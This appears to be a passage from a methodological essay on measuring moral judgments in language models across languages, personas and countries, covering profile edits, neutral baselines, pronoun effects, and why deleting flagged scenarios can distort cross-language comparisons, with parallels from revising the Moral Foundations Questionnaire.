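How researchers build the trait directions also matters here. In an exploratory test on Llama 8B, Hsu and colleagues added these directions to the model's activations and checked whether its answers changed in the pattern of the human correlations. With directions fitted to the 272 students' activations, the changes matched that pattern modestly (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). With directions from artificial profiles with extreme answers, they did not clearly match it (r = 0.14, p = 0.22).

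### Changing one line of a profile

"Conservative" suggests an age, a religion and a region as well as a set of opinions, and any of these could cause a shift under that persona. In a more careful test, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work, then changed one field of the profile and asked again.

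| Field changed | Average shift in the models' answers | Average difference between the human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Level of education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | none detected |

The unit is the standard deviation of the human scores. The human figure for education is unreliable because only 15 of the 263 employees had just a secondary education.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also computed a paired effect size, which divides the average shift by the spread of the shifts. This can be misleading, because if a change of gender moved every profile by almost exactly 0.05, the effect size would be huge even though the answers had barely changed. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest paired effect for gender, 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations. For a moral scenario, the better measure is how far its projection moves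 beyond the average movement of the anchors, divided by the spread of the sound scenarios.

Even the layout of a profile can affect how models rank by similarity to the human data. When 32 of the models received the profile as a paragraph instead of a list, their new ranking correlated at only 0.51 with the original. The paragraph also left out two fields, so layout may not fully explain the difference.

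The audit also compared languages. With the same profiles, average answers to a question differed by 0.26 points between Lithuanian and English, compared with 0.05 between two runs in one language. Stating a nationality is not a substitute for changing the language. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which used models' answers, tested both. On a moral foundations questionnaire, using a country's language or a persona from that country each brought models closer to its people more readily if the model came from there. On the World Values Survey, personas worked better on average for the opposite country. If a scenario is out of line both in Chinese and under a Chinese persona in English, the two results may have different causes.

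### Stated countries and the missing neutral baseline

A prompt that names no country isn't a neutral baseline. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, gave three models everyday situations from 75 countries and measured how far naming the country moved the activation just before the answer. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models. Researchers who use the no-country prompt as the reference are therefore in effect comparing every country with something close to the United States. The average over all the stated countries would be a fairer reference.

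The description of the country should also leave out what its people approve of. When Arif and colleagues added a false statement about local customs, the share of answers that matched the real custom dropped from 58–75% to 16–43%. A moral scenario could shift in the same way, and this would reflect the researcher's description more than what the model had learned about the country.

### What a score near zero means

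Some customs don't exist in the stated country. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined NormAd, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Models have to classify the behaviour in each story as acceptable or not, with "neither" as a third option. The 797 stories labelled neutral pair a situation with a rule from a different cultural region, so the label means that the rule doesn't apply. But a model could reasonably treat "neither" as meaning that the behaviour is neither good nor bad.

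Singh and colleagues asked seven models whether the rule applied and, where it did, whether the behaviour followed it. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the prompt gave only a country instead of stating the rule, the average score for whether the rule applied fell from 0.63 to 0.05, and the score for whether the behaviour followed it fell from 0.88 to 0.53. The first drop may not reflect much of a weakness in the models, because in the neutral stories the prompt names a different country from the one the story was written for, and without the rule the models have nothing to judge as relevant or irrelevant.

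A goodness projection also reduces two questions to one number. Suppose that standing up when a teacher enters scores 0.3 when no country is named and 0 when country C is named. The zero could mean that the custom doesn't exist in C, that it exists but carries no moral weight, or that people there see it as both respectful and servile, so that the two cancel. The neutral score can also shift, because if naming C lowers every projection by 0.1, an act that is neither good nor bad scores −0.1 instead of 0.

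Irrelevance also makes a test for differential functioning harder to interpret. If neither the classroom custom nor the rule about muddy shoes in a temple applies in C, the value for the good act falls from 0.3 to 0 and the value for the bad one rises from −0.3 to 0, so the gaps cancel when the two scenarios are averaged. If many scenarios stop applying, the slope β drops, and the test may flag the few that still apply rather than those that don't.

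A second direction that separates moral from neutral text, like those in Reblitz-Richardson's study, would help distinguish an irrelevant act, which should score low on it, from an act with good and bad sides, which should score high. Researchers would need to check that the second direction isn't partly a copy of the first. In a study by Singh and colleagues, five small open models said a stated rule didn't apply 38 percentage points more often for behaviour that broke the rule than for behaviour that followed it, although the rule applied equally to both. The two large commercial models in the study didn't have this problem when the prompt stated the rule.

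### Pronouns that look like personas

The comparison depends on keeping the scenario's text the same, and it is easy to change that text by accident. A researcher might write "I contradicted my father" for the baseline and "You, a conservative man, contradicted your father" for the persona. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, measured how much such edits matter. They wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", for 14,850 in all. The versions changed "I" to "you", "she" or "they", replaced pronouns with names, or added phrases such as "as a woman".

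Nine models classified every sentence as fair or unfair. They tended to judge sentences in the third person more favourably and those in the second person less favourably. In Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate of the nine, the extremes were sentences about a single non-binary person, which were 19.6% more likely to count as fair, and sentences addressed to a group of men, which were 22.9% more likely to count as unfair. A phrase like "as a man" adds information as well as changing the grammar. The results come from the models' answers, so the effect on projections could be smaller or larger.

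Rewriting every scenario in the second person may mostly produce a shift across the whole condition, which the intercept can absorb. Rewriting only some of them, such as the family scenarios that read awkwardly in the original form, is riskier. Those scenarios could then be flagged together, which would seem to show that the persona has unusual views about authority. Keeping the persona in a separate instruction avoids this. If a scenario has to change, the researcher can run both wordings without a persona and subtract the difference between them.

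## What removing flagged scenarios does to the measure

The easiest way to handle a flagged scenario is to delete it. In the ten-scenario example, the scores average 0 in English and 0.05 in language B. Without scenario 7, about contradicting one's father in public, they average 0.01 and 0.11, so the gap between the languages grows from 0.05 to about 0.10. Whether deleting the scenario improves the measure depends on why it differed from the others.

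If the translator chose the wrong verb, a sound translation would have scored 0.02 instead of −0.48, and the ten scores in language B would have averaged 0.10. Deleting the scenario then gives almost exactly the right gap. But if the translation is accurate, and the model scores the act lower because the texts from which it learned language B condemn it more strongly, then 0.05 was right. In that case the deletion doubles the gap by leaving out the one act that the model judges unusually harshly in language B.

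The effect on authority is larger. The two authority scenarios score 0.17 lower in language B on average. After the deletion, the only one left is standing up when a teacher enters, which scores 0.04 higher in language B. This is a good act, so the authority set no longer contains any example of disrespect.

Deleting the scenario changes the English results too, because the researcher has to drop it from both languages to keep the two averages covering the same acts. In English, the average score of good acts minus that of bad acts rises from 1.0 to 1.1, although there was nothing wrong with the English text.

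### Deleting a real difference

Suppose a larger set has 50 scenarios, ten for each of the five foundations. After the researcher accounts for the condition-wide shift, half of the authority scenarios and half of the purity scenarios score 0.3 lower in language B, because the model really does represent those acts as worse in that language. The average shift is

10 × (−0.3) / 50 = −0.06

A good detection procedure flags exactly these ten scenarios. If the researcher deletes them, the average shift becomes zero, and the share of authority and purity scenarios falls from 20 in 50 (40%) to 10 in 40 (25%). The researcher would then report no difference between the two languages, using a set with fewer scenarios about the foundations on which they differed.

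Weighting every foundation equally would restore the share to 40% but not the difference, because none of the remaining authority and purity scenarios shifted.

The overall average can also make a deletion look harmless. If the five purity scenarios had scored 0.3 higher instead of lower, the overall average shift would have been zero before and after the deletion, even though the deletion would have removed an average shift of −0.15 in authority and +0.15 in purity.

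A researcher can avoid these problems by excluding flagged scenarios from the anchors used to fit the line but still counting them in the average. Scenario 7 should be left out of the fit whatever the cause of its low score, but whether to leave it out of the average is a separate decision.

### Why better agreement proves little

Deleting the scenarios on which two languages disagree makes the languages agree better, even if every scenario is sound. Suppose 200 scenarios have scores in language B that follow the English scores apart from noise. The part that follows English has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.89. If a researcher deletes the 20 scenarios farthest from the fitted line, the correlation among the other 180 rises to about 0.93. It would drop back to about 0.89 if the researcher scored new paraphrases of the same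 180 scenarios.

Refitting the model to the remaining scenarios doesn't undo the selection, as Wallin and Huang point out. The researcher needs data that played no part in the deletion. New paraphrases of the same translation can expose noise but not a wrong verb in that translation, and new models can help expose a misread word. If the researcher used five languages to choose the deletions, a sixth can show whether the remaining scenarios also agree in that language. New scenarios can test a general rule, such as leaving out acts with religious content, but not the deletion of a particular scenario.

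Agreement in new data doesn't prove that the deletions were right. In the example with 50 scenarios, the remaining 40 will probably agree in other models too, because they never shifted. The researcher needs an outside standard, such as ratings from speakers of both languages, to check whether the set still measures what it should. If speakers of language B also rate the ten deleted acts lower, the original 50 scenarios were the better measure.

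### From 116 statements to 36

Psychologists faced similar choices when they revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Atari and colleagues wrote 116 new statements for six foundations and reduced them to 36 in four rounds, using answers from people in 24 countries.

| Countries | People | Statements | Main reasons for dropping statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, India | 840 | 116 to 90 | Weak relation to the foundation, unclear wording |
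| United States, India, Iran | 971 | 90 to 71 | Overlapping content, answers bunched at one end of the scale |
| United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | 71 to 50, including one new statement | Weak relation to the foundation in some countries, overlapping content |
| 19 other countries | 3,902 | 50 to 36 | Relation to more than one foundation |

A difference in average answers was not enough to remove a statement. Atari and colleagues report in their supplement that, in the first round, Indians gave an average of 4.23 out of 5 to the statement that children should learn loyalty to their country, and Americans gave 2.76. The statement is in the final questionnaire, and deleting it because of that gap would have removed one of the clearest differences between the two samples.

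The last round is more open to criticism because Atari and colleagues used the same 3,902 people to drop the final 14 statements and to test the remaining 36. The comparative fit index rose from 0.958 to 0.979 after the deletions, and selection could explain part of that rise. When they fitted the six-factor model to the 19 countries as separate groups, the index was 0.896.

In a further sample of 1,410 people from three populations, the new questionnaire explained an average of 37% of the variance in 30 other measures, such as empathy and religiosity, compared with 30% for the old one. The new questionnaire has a small advantage in this comparison because it has six scores to predict with instead of five. Even so, this result is better evidence of validity than a rise in fit, because the other measures weren't used to choose the statements.

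Purity remained the least comparable foundation. After alignment, 39.5% of its intercepts differed between countries, above the recommended limit of 25%. The other five foundations ranged from 5.3% to 24.6%. Purity has six statements in 19 countries, which gives 114 intercepts, so about 45 differed. Argentina and Chile account for only ten of these, although Atari and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to those two countries.

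The statement that varied most compares the human body to a temple that houses something sacred. It accounts for ten of the parameters that differed, but Atari and colleagues kept it. Deleting it would have lowered the share of differing intercepts only to about 37% (35 of 95), if the other intercepts had stayed the same. The researchers advise caution when comparing average purity scores between countries, which seems better than deleting statements until the share falls below 25%.

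### Which purity is left

Removing purity items can also narrow the meaning of purity that the remaining set measures. The review by Gray and colleagues found about nine understandings of purity, including respect for God, chastity, avoiding disease, disgust, self-control, spiritual integrity and following the natural order. Of the published definitions, 152 of 158 combined at least two of these understandings, as did 129 of 135 ways of measuring purity. The purity items in an early version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire covered at least four.

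The supplement by Atari and colleagues shows what happened to some of the meanings as they developed the new questionnaire. They dropped a statement about controlling one's impulses in the second round, one about disgusting acts that harm nobody in the third, and one about unnatural acts in the fourth. The pool never included a statement about God's approval, which was the subject of the troublesome question in the old version. Of the final six statements, three are about sex: chastity, virginity until marriage, and unease about an unusual sexual fetish. The others are about the body as a temple, natural medicines, and foul language, so some concern for what is natural may remain.

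The three statements about sex also load most strongly on the purity factor, at 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for the other three. If Atari and colleagues had strictly applied the conventional minimum loading of 0.30, purity would have become a scale of sexual attitudes. They accepted some weaker statements to keep each foundation broad.

In the ten-scenario example, two scenarios measure purity: wearing muddy shoes in a temple and fasting for a day. If a researcher deletes the temple scenario because it shifts, the purity score becomes a measure of self-restraint. Moral foundations theorists would call this a loss of coverage. Gray and colleagues, who don't think purity is one thing, would say the researcher had switched to measuring something else. On either view, the old and new purity scores shouldn't share a name without an explanation.

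It would be sensible to label each purity scenario with the kind of purity it concerns before deleting any. If nearly all the flagged scenarios are about chastity, for instance, the researcher can report a difference in chastity instead of treating purity as unreliable.

### Splitting a foundation

Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, improved the fit of the original questionnaire without deleting any of its 30 scored questions. They used answers from five samples of people. In the first sample, they built the model on answers from 1,020 people and tested it on answers from another 1,019.

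Care and fairness kept all six of their questions. The other foundations changed:

- Purity split in two. The questions about God and chastity joined an authority question about the roles of men and women to form a factor called sanctity. The four questions about disgusting or unnatural acts formed the other factor.
- Loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community.
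- Authority lost two questions, the one about men and women and one about a soldier obeying orders, which moved to loyalty to country.

The model also has factors for the two question formats and for the individualizing and binding groups. Two other factors capture general tendencies, which are how left-leaning or right-leaning a person's moral views are and how highly the person rates everything.

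The comparative fit index was 0.963 for the people used to build the model and 0.956 for those held out, so selection seems to have inflated it only slightly. In three further samples, mostly from Western countries, it ranged from 0.964 to 0.971. Among 452 Chinese students it was 0.932, below the usual standard of 0.95 but far above the five-factor model's 0.607. The new model did less well on the Tucker–Lewis index, which penalizes complex models, reaching Zakharin and Bates's own threshold of 0.95 in only one of the six datasets.

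The model was fitted separately in each sample, so a good fit doesn't show that the questions have the same loadings and intercepts in every sample. It does suggest that some apparently faulty questions were in the wrong group. A researcher could likewise report moral scenarios about respect for parents separately from those about obedience to the state if the two kinds shift differently. The foundation needs enough scenarios to split, because one with only two would have a single scenario in each part.

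### Alternatives to deletion

The table shows the gap between the average scores in the two languages under several treatments of scenario 7. The correct gap is 0.10 if the scenario is mistranslated and 0.05 if the difference is real.

| Treatment | Gap if mistranslated | Gap if the difference is real |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delete it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Give it its own expected value in language B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
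| Give it half the weight of the others | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Replace it with another authority scenario | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the new act |
| Translate it again | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Only a new translation gives the right result in both columns, because it corrects any translation error and preserves a real difference. Fluent speakers should approve the new wording before anyone scores it, because a researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the smallest gap is again selecting for agreement.

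Giving the scenario its own expected value means estimating its shift, −0.5, and subtracting it before comparing the languages. This has almost the same effect on the gap as deletion, but the scenario can still help to compare models within language B. Wallin and Huang recommend comparing the consequences of such treatments before deciding how to count an item. If the researcher also reports the estimated shift, readers can still see a real difference even though it no longer affects the average.

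Halving the scenario's weight gives the wrong gap in both cases, but the error is only about half the worst error from keeping or deleting the scenario. This may be a reasonable compromise when nobody can establish the cause, provided the weight is the same in both languages.

Replacing flagged scenarios with new ones from the same foundations keeps the balance between foundations, but the average shift depends on how the new ones are chosen. Suppose the researcher replaces the ten shifted scenarios in the set of 50 without checking the new ones' scores in language B. If half of the new scenarios also shift by −0.3, the average shift will be −0.03, half the original figure. If the researcher accepts only replacements that don't shift, the average shift will be zero, and the set will miss the difference even though authority and purity scenarios still make up 40% of it.

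The simplest alternative is to report the result with and without the flagged scenarios. For scenario 7, the gaps would be 0.05 and 0.10. Readers can then see that these acts score slightly higher in language B either way, but that the size of the gap depends on one scenario.

### Does a comparison need strict invariance?

Deletion would be easier to justify if comparisons were meaningless without full measurement invariance, but researchers who compare values across countries disagree about whether they are. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, reject the view that a failed invariance test proves that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They attribute much of the failure to the mathematical effect of survey scales having a lowest and a highest answer, which leaves a group whose average is near one end little room to vary. For a yes/no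 question, the variance of the answers is 0.25 if half the group says yes, but less than 0.05 if 95% do. The relations between questions can then differ between countries even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, defend this argument with a mathematical proof and an example.

In an earlier exchange, Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, also objected to using internal coherence as the main test of a measure. A set of questions can fail that test and still be strongly related to the outcomes it should predict.

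In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. Part of the dispute is over whether value scores are reflective or formative measures. In a *reflective* measure, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a *formative* measure, the researcher combines parts that needn't correlate, such as rent and food prices in a cost-of-living index. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative without enough theoretical support, and without discussing how much harder formative measures are to validate.

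If goodness is a single trait that causes all the projections, a scenario whose projection doesn't vary with it may be faulty, but the researcher still has to find out why before deleting it. If the score is an index of the model's attitudes across several domains, deleting the purity scenarios removes part of what the score is meant to measure, as leaving out rent would for a cost-of-living index.

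The arithmetic argument is weaker for goodness projections than for surveys, because a projection has no fixed maximum or minimum. It does apply to probabilities and rating scales, as in the comparisons between personas.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much of a measure strict invariance can exclude. Welzel's index of emancipative values covers autonomy, choice, equality and voice. The paper cites an analysis of human survey data in which only the choice part was equivalent across countries, so a researcher who insisted on strict invariance would have to discard the other three.

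Their own study used models' answers to 224 scenarios in which both options are defensible. Twenty models answered in English, and 11 of them also answered in Russian. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers varied the role, topic, language or sampling temperature, although absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. So a set of scenarios may be good enough for ranking models but not for measuring how much scores differ between two languages.

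The degree of invariance a comparison needs also depends on the size of the difference between the languages. In the set of 50, the ten flagged scenarios lower language B's average by 0.06 relative to language A's. If the other 40 score 0.50 higher in language B, the overall gap is 0.44 with the flagged scenarios and 0.50 without them, so language B scores higher either way. If the other 40 score only 0.05 higher, the gap is −0.01 with the flagged scenarios and 0.05 without them, so its sign depends on whether the researcher includes them.

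### A rule for each cause

The table lists what to do after the researcher has looked for the cause of a flag. In every case, the flagged scenario should stay out of the anchors until someone has repaired and retested it.

| Cause | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Translation error | Translate the scenario again and score the new version. If that isn't possible, delete it in all conditions and replace it with an equally severe act from the same foundation. |
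| Misread word | Use a synonym for the comparison of values, and report the original score as a comprehension error, since users may well use the original word. |
| A second property, such as religious content | Keep the scenario, add others that separate this property from the foundation, and adjust for its effect. |
| Real difference in values | Keep the scenario in the average and report its shift. |
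| Unknown | Report the results with and without the scenario, and rely only on conclusions that hold in both. |

The rule matters most when the causes are mixed. If six of the ten flagged scenarios in the set of 50 are mistranslated and four reflect real differences, the correct average shift is 4 × (−0.3) / 50 = −0.024. Keeping all ten unchanged gives −0.06. Deleting all ten gives zero, which is closer, but only because most of the ten are mistranslated. Retranslating the six and keeping the four gives the correct figure and leaves all 50 scenarios in the set.
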